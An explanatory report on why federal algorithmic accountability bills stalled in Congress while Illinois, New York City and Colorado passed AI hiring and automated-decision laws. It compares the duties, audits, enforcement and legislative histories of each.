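# Why federal algorithmic accountability bills stalled while state and city AI laws passed

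## Background: the bills, the laws and who may regulate

Algorithmic accountability means legal duties to test, document and disclose the software that companies use to decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Democrats in Congress have introduced a bill to create such duties, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, four times since 2019, but Congress has never passed it. In the same years, lawmakers in Illinois, New York City and Colorado passed laws on automated decisions.

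Most states, like Congress, have not passed an algorithmic accountability law. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) cites a count of 107 AI laws that 41 states passed in 2024. Most were narrow, on matters such as fake sexual imagery or political advertising, and only Colorado's put broad duties on the companies that build and use automated decision systems. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2025, and Texas legislators cut theirs down heavily before passing it. Colorado's act, the best known of these laws, never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 while urging lawmakers to "significantly improve" it (Forman, Glasser and Shah, *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI*). Two years later, weeks before the act's start date, he signed a narrower replacement. The new law starts on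 January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

Some of the contrast would arise simply because there are fifty states and one Congress. If every legislature, including Congress, had a 5 percent chance (an invented figure) of passing an algorithmic accountability law, Congress would most likely pass nothing, while the chance that at least one of the fifty states passed a law would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. The true figure would be lower because states copy one another's bills, so their chances are not independent. Still, a few state successes and one federal failure are, by themselves, weak evidence that states are better at passing these laws. How each bill moved and where it stopped are better evidence.

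### Automated decision systems

An automated decision system is software that makes, or materially shapes, a decision about a person. For example, an employer might ask job applicants to record video answers, a program analyses the recordings and scores each applicant, and a recruiter interviews only the top scorers. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act* covers this kind of analysis. The firm that built the program is the developer, and the employer that uses it is the deployer.

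Lending works similarly. A lender's model estimates an applicant's risk of default from their income, debts and payment history, and the lender refuses anyone above a cutoff. A loan officer may still sign the decision letter, but if officers nearly always follow the estimate, their involvement rarely changes the outcome. This is why most definitions cover software that influences a decision as well as software that makes one.

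Hiring and lending are consequential decisions, meaning decisions about a person's access to work, housing, credit, health care, education or similar goods. Colorado's 2026 law also lists insurance and essential government services. The federal bill uses the term "critical decision" for the same idea, and its list includes utilities and legal services, as EPIC (2025), a privacy advocacy group that supports the bill, notes.

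The bills and laws differ in how broadly they define the technology they cover. The *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* covers any system, software or process that uses computation and whose result "serves as a basis for a decision or judgment". A spreadsheet formula that ranks loan applicants would seem to count. New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) covers only hiring and promotion. It defines an "automated employment decision tool" as one that issues a simplified output, such as a score or a recommendation, that substantially assists or replaces human discretion. The council named spreadsheets, calculators and junk-mail filters as examples of what the law does not cover. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) falls between the two. It covers many kinds of decision, but the technology must process personal data and "materially influence"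 the outcome.

Lawmakers have worried mainly about unintentional discrimination. Senator Ron Wyden's office announced the first federal bill in *Wyden, Booker, Clarke Introduce Bill Requiring Companies To Target Bias* (2019), which cited a recruiting tool that Amazon had shut down because it was biased against women. In law, a rule or tool has a disparate impact when it is neutral on its face but disadvantages a protected group. For example, a screening program that is never given applicants' sex but passes 40% of men and 20% of women has a disparate impact, whatever its programmers intended.

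Two kinds of test appear repeatedly in the laws. In a bias audit, an outside auditor compares a tool's results across groups such as sex and race. An impact assessment is a broader written study of how a system affects people, which the company does itself or commissions. It can cover accuracy, privacy and the chance to appeal as well as bias.

Algorithmic accountability rules differ from rules on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which statutes often define by the computing power used to train them. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, the fear behind frontier rules is that an advanced model could help nonexperts build weapons of mass destruction or carry out large cyberattacks. Frontier rules apply to a model and its developer whether or not anyone uses the model to make decisions about people, while algorithmic accountability rules apply to the use of a system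 for such decisions, even if the system is a crude scoring formula. Both can apply to one product, since an employer may ask a frontier model to rank résumés. The sponsors of the 2023 federal bill said that it covered generative AI when companies used it for critical decisions (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden, Booker and Clarke Introduce Bill to Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

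### How a bill becomes law

A member of the House or Senate introduces a bill, and the chamber refers it to the committee that handles the subject. Most bills never leave committee. *What Does Congress Do* explains that committees receive far more bills than they can pursue, and that the chair picks which ones get a hearing or a markup, the session at which members amend the text and vote on it. A bill that clears committee needs floor time, which the majority's leaders largely control, and then a majority vote in the House. In the Senate, ending debate on most bills takes 60 of the 100 votes. Both chambers must pass the same text. The president can then sign or veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Each stage at which one person, committee or minority can stop the bill is called a veto point. Every unpassed bill lapses when a two-year Congress ends, and its sponsors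 have to start again. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) notes that many bills do not follow this sequence, and leaders often fold one measure into a larger package.

The Algorithmic Accountability Act has never got past the first of these stages. The original Senate bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (Congressional Record, 2019). The 2025 version went to the same committee, and the bill-tracking service LegiScan lists no other action on it (*Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025*, 2025). The House version went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce.

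State legislatures follow a similar process, usually with two chambers and a governor who can veto, but they can move very fast. Colorado's 2026 law went from introduction to signature in thirteen days, although lawmakers had been arguing over the subject for two years. Senators introduced the bill on May 1, one Senate committee amended it on May 5 and another on May 6, and the full Senate passed it 34 to 1 on May 7. Two House committees and the first House floor debate took up the bill on May 8, and the House passed it 57 to 6 on May 9. The Senate accepted the House's changes on May 12, and the governor signed the bill on May 14. States can move fast more easily when one party holds a trifecta, meaning both chambers and the governorship, as Democrats did in Colorado. At the federal level, a trifecta means both chambers and the presidency.

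New York City's legislature has one chamber, a council of 51 members. A committee holds a public hearing, may amend the bill and votes on it, and the full council then needs 26 votes to pass it (City & State, 2021). The mayor has 30 days to sign or veto the bill, and 34 members can override a veto. If the mayor does nothing, the bill becomes law, according to the New York City Council. Local Law 144 became law this way after the council passed it on November 10, 2021, and the mayor returned it unsigned. The mayor had earlier sent the council a message of necessity, which certifies that a local law needs immediate passage (Public.Law, *N.Y. Municipal Home Rule Law Section 20*). Passing a bill through this faster procedure requires a two-thirds vote.

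### Who may regulate: preemption

States have a general power, which courts call the police power, to govern for the health, safety and welfare of their people. Congress has only the powers the Constitution grants it, chiefly the power over interstate commerce. So a state can regulate hiring software without federal permission. Cities get their authority from their state. But the Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", so federal law can displace state and local laws, which is called preemption.

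The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) divides preemption into express and implied kinds. In express preemption, the simplest kind, Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate some matter. For instance, a 1978 statute barred states from making rules on airline "rates, routes, or services". Judges infer the implied kinds from a federal law's structure and purpose.

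Field preemption occurs when federal regulation of a subject is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that it leaves no room for the states, as in nuclear safety. Conflict preemption is narrower and comes in two forms. In the first, a company cannot obey both the federal and the state rule. The Supreme Court has found such a conflict even where the company could have avoided it by no longer selling the product. In the second, a company can obey both, but the state rule is an obstacle to what Congress wanted to achieve.

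Judges have sometimes started from a presumption against preemption, under which federal law leaves the states' traditional powers alone unless Congress clearly meant otherwise. The Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently. Congress can also protect certain state laws, by name or category, with a savings clause. Even when a statute has an express clause on preemption, a court can still find implied preemption beyond the clause's terms.

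In practice, drafters of a federal AI law choose between a floor, which sets a minimum and lets states go further, and a ceiling, which forbids states to go further. The 2025 Algorithmic Accountability Act would set a floor, and it has a section headed "No preemption". Congress came close to a pure ceiling with food labels, where, as Fu and Phillips-Robins recount, it wrote strict national rules that states could enforce but not change. Companies that operate nationwide tend to want a ceiling because they object to the "patchwork", the critics' word for differing state and local rules that apply to the same company.

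A moratorium is a federal ban, for a set number of years, on making or enforcing state AI laws. The proposal that reached the Senate in 2025 would have stopped the enforcement of most such laws without putting federal rules in their place. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that this would be unusual, because Congress has typically replaced the state rules it displaced. They add that the Supreme Court does not let Congress forbid states to legislate in a field unless Congress also regulates the private companies or people involved, so a moratorium without federal rules is open to legal challenge.

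### Timeline, 2019 to 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 10, 2019 | Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke introduce the first Algorithmic Accountability Act |
| August 9, 2019 | The Illinois video interview law is enacted, to take effect on January 1, 2020 |
| November 10, 2021 | The New York City Council passes Local Law 144, which becomes law in December without the mayor's signature |
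| February 2022 | The sponsors introduce the second version of the federal bill |
| July 5, 2023 | New York City starts enforcing Local Law 144, six months after it took effect |
| September 21, 2023 | The sponsors introduce the third federal version |
| May 17, 2024 | Governor Polis signs the Colorado AI Act, with a start date of February 1, 2026 |
| June 25, 2025 | Wyden introduces the fourth federal version in the Senate; Clarke follows in the House on September 19 |
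| July 1, 2025 | The Senate votes 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill |
| August 28, 2025 | Polis signs a law that postpones the Colorado act to June 30, 2026 |
| December 11, 2025 | President Trump signs an executive order that directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court |
| May 14, 2026 | Polis signs the law that repeals and replaces the Colorado act |
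| November 3, 2026 | Midterm elections choose the Congress that meets in January 2027, when the fourth federal version lapses |

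## What each bill and law asks of a company

A hypothetical company with 2,000 employees and $300 million in annual revenue is hiring in Chicago, New York and Denver. Applicants record video answers to set questions. Software from a vendor with $8 million in revenue scores each recording from 0 to 100, and recruiters use the scores to decide whom to invite to a live interview.

In Chicago, the company must get each applicant's consent before the software scores the video. In New York, it may need an outside audit of the software every year, depending on how much weight recruiters give the score. In Denver, from January 1, 2027, it will have to give an explanation to every applicant it rejects with the software's help. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, if Congress passed it, would also require the company to study the software's effects and report to a federal agency every year, wherever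 the job was.

### The federal bill

The Senate version of the 2025 bill, S. 2164, would cover the company, whatever its headcount, because it averages more than $50 million a year in revenue and uses software in hiring, which is one of the bill's critical decisions. The bill would also cover a company worth more than $250 million, or one that uses identifying information about more than a million people, households or devices to develop or run such software. A small online lender with files on two million borrowers would therefore be covered, while a builder with $30 million in revenue and a few hundred job applicants a year probably would not.

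The vendor faces a lower threshold of $5 million in revenue or $25 million in value if it expects a company that meets the higher threshold to use its software for critical decisions. With $8 million in revenue, the vendor would also have to assess its software. Under the bill, selling or licensing a system counts as deploying it, so both companies are deployers, although the vendor would be a developer under Colorado's law.

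The Senate text applies even when recruiters make the final decision, although the Office of Congresswoman Yvette D. Clarke (2025) introduced the House version with a complaint about corporations that "offload the final decision" to AI. One gap in the bill is that it covers only companies under the jurisdiction of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency. Banks fall outside that jurisdiction, so a bank could use the same interview software and have no obligations under the bill.

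If the bill passed, the FTC would have two years to write regulations for these duties, and the regulations would take effect two years after that. If Congress had passed the bill on the day Senator Wyden introduced it in June 2025, and the FTC had used all its time, the company's duties would have begun in June 2029.

The main duty is the impact assessment, which the company would have to do before it started using the software and keep up for as long as it used it. The company would first describe how recruiters picked candidates before and what was wrong with that process. It would then test how well the software performs, in trials and in real use, and whether its performance differs by race, sex, age, disability and several other traits, including combinations of them. It would have to document where the vendor's training data came from and whether the people in it had consented. It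 would also have to assess whether applicants get notice and can opt out, and how they can contest a result. It would have to consult its own staff and outsiders, such as advocates for the groups affected, and keep the records for three years after it stopped using the software.

Most of these requirements apply only "to the extent possible", and the company may list the ones it could not meet and explain why. Two of the explanations the bill suggests fit this company well, since it may not know how the vendor built the software and may lack data on applicants' race because that is too sensitive to collect. An employer that buys its software could end up with a long list of unmet requirements. The bill directs the FTC to consider that companies may need information from their suppliers, but it does not itself require the vendor to provide it.

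If the assessment shows that the software gives women lower scores than equally qualified men, the company would have to try to eliminate or reduce the harm in a timely manner. If it left some of the harm in place, it would have to record why, including the compelling interest that justified doing so and why nothing else would serve that interest. The bill does not forbid the use of a biased tool. Its sponsors left that to existing discrimination law and focused on making companies look for bias and record what they find.

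The company could keep the full assessment in its own files, but it would have to send the FTC a summary report before first using the software and another every year, with test results and any differences between groups. The FTC would run a searchable online repository that lists each company, the decision its software helps make, the data sources where possible, and the kinds of measure used to judge performance, with a link to any instructions for appeals. The bill does not require the repository to include test results, so an applicant could learn from it that a company scores video interviews, but not necessarily that women score lower.

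The FTC would treat a violation like a breach of its rules on unfair or deceptive practices. A state attorney general could also sue in federal court on behalf of residents, after notifying the FTC, which could join the case. The bill would not give applicants a right to sue. It would fund a new technology bureau at the FTC with at least 50 staff and allow 25 more in the agency's consumer enforcement division. Because the bill would not preempt state or local law, the company would have to meet the federal duties as well as those described below.

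Earlier versions required less of companies. The 2019 bill required assessments of "high-risk" systems, and of the privacy and security of systems that hold personal information, but let each company decide whether to publish anything. The 2022 version reorganized the bill around critical decisions and added the summary reports, the repository and the new FTC staff. The 2023 text already has the 2025 Senate bill's wording on which companies it covers. The 2025 House and Senate bills use different central terms. According to Congress Docket's summary, *To direct the Federal Trade Commission to require impact assessments*, the House bill applies to a "covered algorithm", meaning a process that uses machine learning, artificial intelligence or similar techniques. The interview software falls under both definitions, but a simple spreadsheet formula might fall only under the Senate's broader one.

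A second federal bill, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025), would go further. It opens with a section on discrimination, then covers evaluations before a system is deployed and assessments afterwards. Emerging Technology Observatory's *HR 6356 Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* summarizes it as a bill to prevent discrimination and disparate impacts. The FTC and the states would enforce it, and individuals could also sue, so a rejected applicant could take the company to court herself.

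### Illinois

Two Illinois laws apply to the Chicago jobs. Under the Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, before the company asks for a recording, it must tell applicants that AI may analyze it, explain how the AI works and what kinds of characteristics it evaluates, and get their consent. The act does not define artificial intelligence or specify how detailed the explanation must be. A sentence or two about word choice and tone of voice might be enough.

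The company may not run the software on applicants who refuse. But the act does not require it to offer them another way to apply, so an applicant who wants the job has little choice.

The company may share a video only with people whose expertise or technology it needs to evaluate the applicant, so it can send recordings to the vendor for scoring. It is less clear whether the vendor may then use them to improve its product. If an applicant asks for deletion, the company has 30 days to delete the video and must have everyone else with a copy do the same, so its contract with the vendor needs to let it require deletion.

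An amendment in force since 2022 added a reporting duty for employers that rely solely on the AI analysis to decide who gets an in-person interview. They must record the race and ethnicity of applicants who do and do not get one, and of those they hire, and report the figures every year to the state's Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity, which checks them for signs of racial bias. A company whose software automatically rejected everyone who scored below 70 would have to report, but if a recruiter looked over the scores before rejecting anyone, the company could argue that it did not rely solely on the software. The reports cover race and ethnicity but not sex, so they would not reveal whether a tool marked women down.

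The act sets no penalties and names no agency to enforce its rules on notice, consent and deletion. It also does not say whether an applicant can sue.

The other law is more demanding in one respect. Amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act, the state's general discrimination law, have covered AI in employment since January 1, 2026. According to J. J. Keller, a publisher of compliance guidance, an employer's use of AI in recruitment, hiring, promotion and other employment decisions must not result in discrimination, whether or not the employer intended it. If software scores people with foreign accents lower and a company rejects them for jobs in which an accent makes no difference, the company could be liable for national origin discrimination even if nobody there or at the vendor had thought about accents. The company could not defend itself by citing the vendor's assurances, because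 the duty falls on the employer.

The company must also notify employees and applicants that it uses AI in such decisions. The amendments left the Illinois Department of Human Rights to set the form and timing of the notice by rule. The amendments also forbid employers from using ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected trait, because neighborhoods are often segregated by race.

The amendments do not require any testing. If the company does not check its scores for bias, it may first hear of a problem when an applicant files a charge with the Department of Human Rights. The applicant can later take the case to the state's Human Rights Commission or to court.

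### New York City

For its New York jobs, the company first has to determine whether its software counts as an automated employment decision tool. The final rule from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, limits the statute's phrase "substantially assist or replace" to three situations: the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment. The rule is printed with the statute in the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021).

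The choice of weights can therefore decide whether the law applies, even when the same software marks down the same applicants. The company needs an audit if recruiters give the video score 40% of the weight and the résumé and a work sample 30% each, but not if they weight all three equally and never let the score overrule the rest. The rule also excludes software in which people, rather than a computer, choose all the inputs and set their importance.

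According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), New York City's law applies if the job is at an office in the city at least part of the time, or is fully remote but attached to such an office. It does not apply when an employer uses software to search a résumé bank for people to invite to apply, because those people have not yet applied.

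If the company gives the video score the most weight, an independent auditor must have tested the software within the past year. The auditor must not have helped build, sell or use the tool, and must not work for the company or the vendor or have a financial stake in either. The vendor can arrange the audit and supply it to its customers, but the company must make sure that one exists.

The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, which is each group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Suppose that 100 men and 80 women apply for the New York jobs, and the software passes 40 of the men and 24 of the women on to a live interview. The selection rate is 40 ÷ 100 = 40% for men and 24 ÷ 80 = 30% for women. The impact ratio is therefore 1.00 for men and 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75 for women, meaning that women were three-quarters as likely as men to get an interview. The auditor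 repeats the calculation for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Asian women or Black men.

The law sets no pass mark. A company may keep using software with a ratio of 0.75, even though federal guidelines on employee selection treat a ratio below four-fifths (0.80) as a sign of possible discrimination. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection says that the law requires no specific action whatever the audit finds, but that employers must still obey the laws against discrimination. The audit produces a public number that an applicant's lawyer could use in a discrimination case.

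If the software only scores applicants and does not select them, the auditor instead uses the scoring rate, the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. This measure can miss a large gap. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 80 women score above the median, both rates are 50%, and the required audit would report an impact ratio of 1.00 for women. But if recruiters interview only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of those are men and 4 are women, then 16% of men and 5% of women get an interview, a ratio of 0.31.

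When a group is small, one selection can change its ratio substantially. In New York City's worked example, Native American women have the lowest ratio, 0.789, because the tool selected 7 of 17. One more selection would have raised it to about 0.90. The rule lets an auditor leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and these women were about 0.7% of the 2,571 applicants. The auditor would still have to publish their number and selection rate and justify leaving them out. That seems a sensible compromise, although it gives the smallest groups the least protection from the audit.

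The data for the audit should come from real use of the tool, but an employer may rely on data pooled from several employers if it has contributed its own or has never used the tool before. The pooled data may come from outside New York and from employers hiring for different kinds of jobs. A pooled audit could therefore show a ratio near 1.00 for software that works badly for an employer's own openings. If there is too little real data, the auditor can use test data and explain how it was produced.

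Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and the auditor is not allowed to infer either. The federal bill mentions ZIP codes as one way for a company to estimate such traits when it looks for unequal results. Illinois bars employers from using ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected trait, and it is unclear whether a company there could use them even to test for bias. A company that wanted one method for all its offices would do best to ask applicants directly, even though some will not answer.

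Before it uses the software, the company must post a summary of the audit in the employment section of its website. The summary must include the date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, their selection or scoring rates, the impact ratios and the number of people whose race or sex is unknown. It must stay up for at least six months after the company last uses the tool. New York's law gives applicants more here than the federal bill would, because anyone can read the figures for each group.

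The company must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use the tool, and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. An applicant who lives in New Jersey has no right to the notice, even for a job in Manhattan. A general notice on the company's careers page is enough. The notice must include instructions for requesting an alternative process or an accommodation, but under the rule the company need not provide an alternative. On written request, the company must disclose what data it collects, where the data comes from and how long it keeps the data.

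The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and any others on the same day, and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use without a valid audit is a separate violation. If the company used the software on thirty days without an audit, it would owe between $14,500 and $44,000, a small sum for a business with $300 million in revenue. Missing notices could cost more, because each applicant the company fails to notify is a separate violation. Failing to notify 200 applicants could bring fines of up to $100,000 even if every violation fell on the first day.

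The department takes complaints about missing audits and notices, and the city's lawyers can go to court. Complaints about discrimination go to the city's Commission on Human Rights. The law does not explicitly give applicants a new right to sue over a missing audit, but it preserves any right to sue they already have.

### Colorado

Colorado has written two sets of duties for the Denver jobs, one in its 2024 act and one in the law that replaced it. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), the 2024 act was billed as the country's first "comprehensive AI law". Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that a federal court blocked enforcement of the act in April 2026 while a lawsuit against it was pending.

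The 2024 act would have required the company to use reasonable care to protect applicants from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment or impact caused by an AI system. The vendor would have had a similar duty. The company would have had to maintain a written risk management program and complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of any major change to the software. It would have had to tell applicants about the software beforehand, explain any rejection, and let them correct wrong data and appeal to a person. If it found that the software had discriminated, it would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general.

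Reasonable care is a vague standard, so the act offered companies some certainty. If the company had done all the required paperwork, a court would have presumed that it had taken reasonable care, and the attorney general would have had to prove otherwise. A company that followed every step could have had a good defense even if it found that its software still disadvantaged women. Illinois offers no such presumption. The act also excused many employers with fewer than 50 staff from the program and the assessments, but this company is far too large to qualify. Business critics objected to the breadth of these two duties, according to Lathrop GPM (2026).

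The Colorado General Assembly's replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops the duty of care, the risk program and the impact assessments. It focuses instead on what the company tells applicants and what they can do about a decision. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the change as a shift from regulating "high-risk" AI systems to regulating the use of automated technology in consequential decisions.

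Colorado's new law covers more uses of the interview software than New York's does. A score "materially influences" a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking applicants. If recruiters weighted the video score, the résumé and the work sample equally, New York's law would not apply but Colorado's almost certainly would. Colorado's law also protects people who live elsewhere and apply for a job in the state. It does not cover software that summarizes or translates an interview for a recruiter, unless the software also produces a score, ranking or other inference that materially influences the result.

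The vendor must also give the company a description of the software's intended uses, its known harmful uses and limitations, and the categories of data used to train it. It must provide instructions for monitoring and human review, and give notice of significant updates. Under the federal bill, an employer might have to assess software it knows little about, and these disclosures would help with that problem. The vendor can withhold trade secrets, but it must tell the company when it holds back information the company needs for its own disclosures.

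The company must give notice before it uses the score, and a prominent notice on the application page is enough. It has a heavier duty after it rejects someone. Suppose 150 people apply for the Denver jobs and 20 get a live interview. If the score materially influenced the decisions to reject the other 130, the company has 30 days to send each of them a plain-language account of the decision and the software's role in it. It must also explain how they can find out the software's name, version and developer and the kinds of personal data it used, and how they can exercise their rights to correction and review.

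A rejected applicant can correct inaccurate personal data. If the software recorded two years of experience when she had twelve, the company must fix it. But this right does not cover opinions, predictions or scores, so she cannot have a score of 41 changed to 71 because she thinks she interviewed well. She can ask for a human review instead. The reviewer must have the power to overturn the decision, must look at the underlying evidence (here, presumably, the video) and may not simply default to the score.

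The company has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the law does not define. If 130 people asked for a review, the company might argue that watching every video again would defeat the purpose of the software. The right's usefulness will probably depend on how often that argument succeeds. The law gives the attorney general until January 1, 2027, to adopt rules on the reviews and the notices that follow a rejection.

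Both companies must keep compliance records for at least three years. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Before acting on a fixable violation, the attorney general must give the company 60 days to correct it, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. This requirement expires in 2030. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take less than half of one employee's time, which suggests that lawmakers did not expect many cases.

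The law does not give applicants a new right to sue, but they can still sue under Colorado's existing discrimination laws. A court would then divide the fault between the company and the vendor. The vendor would be liable only if the company had used the software as intended or as agreed in the contract. The law also voids most contract terms that would make one of them pay for the other's discrimination, so a large vendor could not use its standard contract to shift all the risk to employers.

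### Duties, enforcement and lawsuits

The table includes Colorado's 2024 act for comparison.

| Bill or law | Who must do what | Who enforces | Can individuals sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025 (Senate bill, not passed) | Larger companies and their vendors: assess impact before and during use, report to the FTC every year, try to reduce harm | FTC and state attorneys general | No right in the bill |
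| AI Civil Rights Act of 2025 (House bill, not passed) | Developers and deployers: avoid discrimination, evaluate systems before use and every year | FTC and states | Yes |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act | Employers: notify, explain, get consent, limit sharing, delete on request; report race and ethnicity if they rely solely on AI | No agency named for most duties | The act does not say |
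| Illinois Human Rights Act amendments | Employers: avoid discriminatory results from AI, give notice, do not use ZIP codes as a proxy | Illinois Department of Human Rights and Human Rights Commission | Yes, after filing a charge |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies: get a yearly bias audit, publish the results, notify applicants | Department of Consumer and Worker Protection and the city's lawyers | No express new right; existing rights remain |
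| Colorado's 2024 act (repealed) | Developers and deployers: use reasonable care. Deployers: run a risk program, assess impact, give notice and reasons, allow appeals | Attorney general | No |
| Colorado's 2026 law (from January 1, 2027) | Developers: document the system. Deployers: give notice, explain rejections, correct data, offer human review. Both: keep records | Attorney general | No new right; discrimination suits remain |

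## How Illinois, New York City and Colorado passed their laws

Opposition to the three laws varied widely. No Illinois senator voted against the video interview law in 2019. Four New York City council members voted against the bias audit law in 2021, and about a third of the Colorado House voted against the AI act of 2024.

### Illinois, 2019

Jaime Andrade, a Democratic state representative from Chicago, was studying for a master's degree at DePaul University when his data analytics class discussed software that judges job applicants by their facial expressions. He had not heard of such software, and after some research he decided that applicants had a right to know about it, according to TechTarget's *A backlash emerges over automated interviewing*. Andrade also chaired the state House committee on cybersecurity, data analytics and IT. He filed his bill on February 13, 2019, and the House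 Labor and Commerce Committee approved it 25 to 0 three weeks later, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 2557* (2019).

The full House took up the bill on March 27. Andrade told members about a hotel that had received 48,000 applications and automatically dismissed 28,000 of them based on three-minute videos. He did not name the hotel, and nobody in the chamber challenged the figures. He also said the applicants' answers had nothing to do with the dismissals. That was probably an overstatement, since TechTarget describes software that analyzes word choice as well as tone of voice and expression.

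Republicans mostly sought assurance that the bill would do very little. In the Illinois House of Representatives' *Transcription Debate* (2019), Representative Wheeler asked whether it was "really just a notification mandate", and Andrade agreed that it was. Andrade added that he did not want to create paperwork, so an employer could give the notice by email or even by word of mouth.

Andrade had wanted more and described the video bill as "baby steps". He had a second bill that would have stopped employers from using data analytics to work out an applicant's race or neighborhood, but it was stuck behind a larger ethics package.

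The only strong objection came from a fellow Chicago Democrat, Mary Flowers, who thought the bill was too weak. Andrade had explained that vendors build their models from recordings of an employer's best current staff. Flowers replied that if those staff included no Black or Hispanic people, the software would reject applicants like her, and a company that had given notice could then claim to be following the law. "You're giving them a way out," she said. Andrade answered that companies were already using the software without telling anyone, and that nothing in his bill made discrimination legal. The bill took away none of applicants' existing rights, but it did nothing to help them find out whether the software was biased. The House passed it 101 to 3, with four members voting present.

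The House vote drew businesses' attention to the bill. The Illinois Chamber of Commerce asked for changes, and the Senate made one that was important to employers, requiring them to delete a video only if the applicant asked, rather than within 30 days of the end of hiring. HireVue, a leading vendor of the software, supported the law. The Senate amendment also removed the requirements that notice and consent be in writing, and replaced a reference to "facial expressions" with one to the video interview as a whole (LegiScan's *Bill Amendment* (2019)). The new wording slightly broadened the law to cover software that analyzes only what people say.

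On May 23, a day before the Senate's deadline for passing House bills, Iris Martinez, the bill's Senate sponsor, described it in one sentence and offered to take questions. The Illinois Senate's *Senate Transcript* (2019) records no questions. The Senate passed the bill 58 to 0, with 39 Democrats and 19 Republicans in favor (LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2019)). The House accepted the amendment 115 to 0, and Governor J. B. Pritzker, a Democrat, signed the bill on August 9.

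In 2021 Rep. Jaime Andrade won passage of the amendment that requires some employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity. The House also passed his HB 1811, which he presented in *Andrade Bill Fighting Racial Bias in Predictive Data Analytics Passes House*, but it did not become law. In 2024 he and Rep. Abdelnasser Rashid won passage of HB 3773, according to the Illinois House Democrats. That bill became the Human Rights Act amendments, which ban discriminatory results. Illinois thus adopted something close to the rule Flowers had asked for five years earlier.

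### New York City, 2020 to 2021

Laurie Cumbo, the majority leader of the New York City Council, sponsored Int. 1894, which originally regulated the sale of automated hiring tools rather than their use. The Committee on Technology held a hearing on the bill on November 13, 2020. CDIA (2020), a trade association for credit bureaus and background-check companies, filed a letter of opposition. Civil rights groups also opposed the bill because they thought it would do more harm than good.

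Twelve groups, including the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, the Legal Aid Society and the National Employment Law Project, told Cumbo in a letter that they could not support the draft (Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, *Int. 1894-2020*, 2020). The New York Civil Liberties Union, one of the twelve, also sent Daniel Schwarz to the hearing, where he argued that the bill would give vendors cover to keep selling discriminatory systems (Schwarz, *Testimony of Daniel Schwarz*, 2020). His argument was similar to what Flowers had said in Illinois.

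Schwarz pointed out that a rule on sales would miss employers that already had a tool or built their own, as Amazon had done with the recruiting tool it later scrapped. The draft also did not say who should carry out the audits, so a vendor could audit its own tool or hire a friendly firm and report no bias.

The twelve groups also had a more technical objection. City law measures disparate impact among the people who apply for, or could fill, a particular job, and a vendor that tests its tool before selling it does not yet have data on those people. The same tool might treat men and women alike among warehouse applicants and very differently among nursing applicants, and nobody could tell without the employers' data.

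The council rewrote the bill over the following year and gave the groups part of what they wanted.

| What the groups asked for in 2020 | What the 2021 law does |
|---|---|
| Cover employers that use a tool, as well as vendors that sell one | Covers employers and employment agencies that use one |
| Audits by independent third parties | Requires an independent auditor every year |
| Protection for other discrimination claims | Preserves existing rights to sue and the powers of the Commission on Human Rights |
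| Results sent to the Commission, with as much as possible made public | Requires a summary on the employer's own website |
| A definition that covers any software that aids a hiring decision | Covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion |
| Tests for accessibility and a search for less discriminatory alternatives | Requires neither |
| Penalties for selling or using a biased tool | Has none |
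| A right for applicants to sue, with attorneys' fees | Creates no express new right |

They mostly got their way on who must arrange an audit and who may do one, but mostly lost on what happens afterwards, which they had cared about a great deal. Without a right to sue, they wrote, even the best possible law would be "little more than a dead letter".

The full council voted on November 10, 2021, with Cumbo in the chair. CDIA gives the result as 38 to 4, with six members absent. The bill had 18 sponsors by then (New York City Council's *Int. No. 1894-A*). It was one item in a long meeting that also covered construction labor brokers, building safety and Harlem apartments (New York City Council's *Minutes of the Proceedings for the Stated Meeting*, 2021).

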